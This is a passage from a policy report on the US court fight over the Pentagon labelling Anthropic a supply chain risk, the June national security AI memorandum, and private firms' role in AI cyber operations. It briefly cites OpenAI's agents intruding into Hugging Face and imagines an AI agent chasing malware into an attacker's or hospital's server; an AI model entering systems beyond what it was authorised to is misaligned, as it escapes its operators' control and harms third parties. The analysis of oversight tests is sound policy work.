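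The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, citing the active military conflict. In September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to withhold functions the department considered necessary and authorized by contract. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco ruling because the law in that case required a bad motive.

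Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Formosa Deportiva, she argued that a supplier that openly enforces its own limits is not the kind of danger this law lets the government act against.

The judges disagreed about whether a supplier's intent matters. On the majority's reading, the law can apply because a supplier has the power to withhold a function, even if it announces its limits in advance. Anthropic objects that this turns a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor. The objection has force, because most software companies can change their products through updates. The majority would answer that Anthropic had also built restrictions into Claude and refused the department's terms. But another supplier that negotiated openly for limits on use could be in the same position.

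The exclusion covers Pentagon work, and other agencies can still buy from Anthropic under the September ruling. The government had already described the designation at issue in the San Francisco case more narrowly in court than in its public announcements. Judge Lin's order describes a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers told the court contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department.

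Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

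### When the government is the party to restrain

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* separates two questions in the dispute: who controls a system after deployment, and what the system may lawfully do. The June memorandum answers the first question by requiring agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

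This demand is reasonable on its own. A unit under fire shouldn't lose its software because of a disagreement with the company that supplies it, and a government can insist on reliable supply while agreeing to limits on use.

The memorandum contains much less about limits. It bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but the government decides what to authorize, and a programme can be lawful because Congress has never considered it. It also creates no rights enforceable in court.

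An authority test does little to restrain the body that grants approval. The Pentagon writes Directive 3000.09, approves weapons under it and can waive the senior review. The process can catch an unreliable weapon or an officer who exceeds orders, but it is much less likely to stop a use that the department's leaders want. Outsiders may not learn of such a use, because the revised targeting doctrine is unpublished and the June memorandum has a classified annex.

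The advantage of the authority test is accountability. Under the memorandum, commanders and agency heads remain responsible for protecting civil liberties at every level of command. Investigators can ask who approved a strike, a court-martial can try an officer, and Congress can question the secretary or cut the budget. Voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive, and the company could abandon its restrictions under commercial pressure. If every supplier set its own limits, a commander might also have to learn which missions each product would not support.

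A supplier's refusal is a weak restraint because the government can buy from someone else. The memorandum directs agencies to bring in models from several companies quickly. Bondar and Mande go further, proposing that the military own the software that coordinates its drones, partly to protect it from decisions by company executives.

Anthropic has a stronger claim to a say over reliability than over surveillance, because a developer may know more than its customer about how a model fails. Evidence that Claude misidentifies targets should go to the directive's review, where the officials who sign would have to address it. How closely a government may watch its citizens is a political question, and Congress has the strongest claim to answer it. If Congress banned bulk AI surveillance of Americans, "all lawful purposes" would no longer include it, whichever company supplied the model.

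### Private firms and offensive cyber operations

Governments can also bring private companies into their own attacks. A US company has no general right to break into a foreign criminal's server on its own initiative, even to recover stolen files. Without the server owner's permission, it must act as part of a government operation to rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's exemption for official work. Courts can authorize narrower actions, for example by allowing Microsoft to seize internet domains that criminals used to control infected computers.

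*AI-Cyber Operations* (Bearman, 2026) presents AI cyber operations as a new area for public-private partnerships and argues that government and industry must create appropriate safeguards for the United States to take the lead. Companies have the strongest models and many of the engineers, while the state has the legal power to authorize an intrusion.

A partnership would need a clear list of targets and a named official to approve each operation. It would also need a rule for innocent third parties, because attackers often work through hijacked computers. If an AI agent follows a criminal's traffic into a hospital's server, the order against the criminal may not cover the hospital.

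Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to cyber operations, but its tests would adapt well to them. A company could be required to show that its agent stays within approved systems and time limits, and that it stops or asks an operator when it can't. The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows why that evidence matters.

*Operating AI in the Gray Zone* (Plummer, 2025) starts with intended use. It classifies how states use AI in the "gray zone", the contest between peace and open war that includes cyber campaigns, propaganda and economic pressure. Plummer draws on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that different areas of life have their own moral rules. By that reasoning, the same software may be acceptable for finding enemy destroyers but not for targeting voters.

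| Category | Examples | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Mass deception with deepfakes or invented personas, interference in another country's democratic processes, surveillance of civilians outside conflict zones | None would make them acceptable |
| Restricted | Predicting an adversary's wartime decisions, enforcing sanctions, automated detection of disinformation campaigns | Limited scope, audits by policymakers and clear attribution |
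| Permissive | Early warning, protecting critical infrastructure, identifying foreign disinformation | Very few |

Unlike an authority test, the prohibited category would restrain the government as well as its contractors. But Plummer wants the National Security Council staff to write the framework under an executive order, so a president could change it unless Congress put it into law.

The categories are also hard to apply. Detecting disinformation appears under both "restricted" and "permissive". Plummer doesn't classify breaking into a foreign network, though he says the lists are not exhaustive. Protecting a power grid from cyber attack is listed as permissive, but a company hired to protect one might want its AI agent to enter the attacker's server and delete the malware there. The purpose would be defensive, but the agent would still be breaking into someone else's computer.
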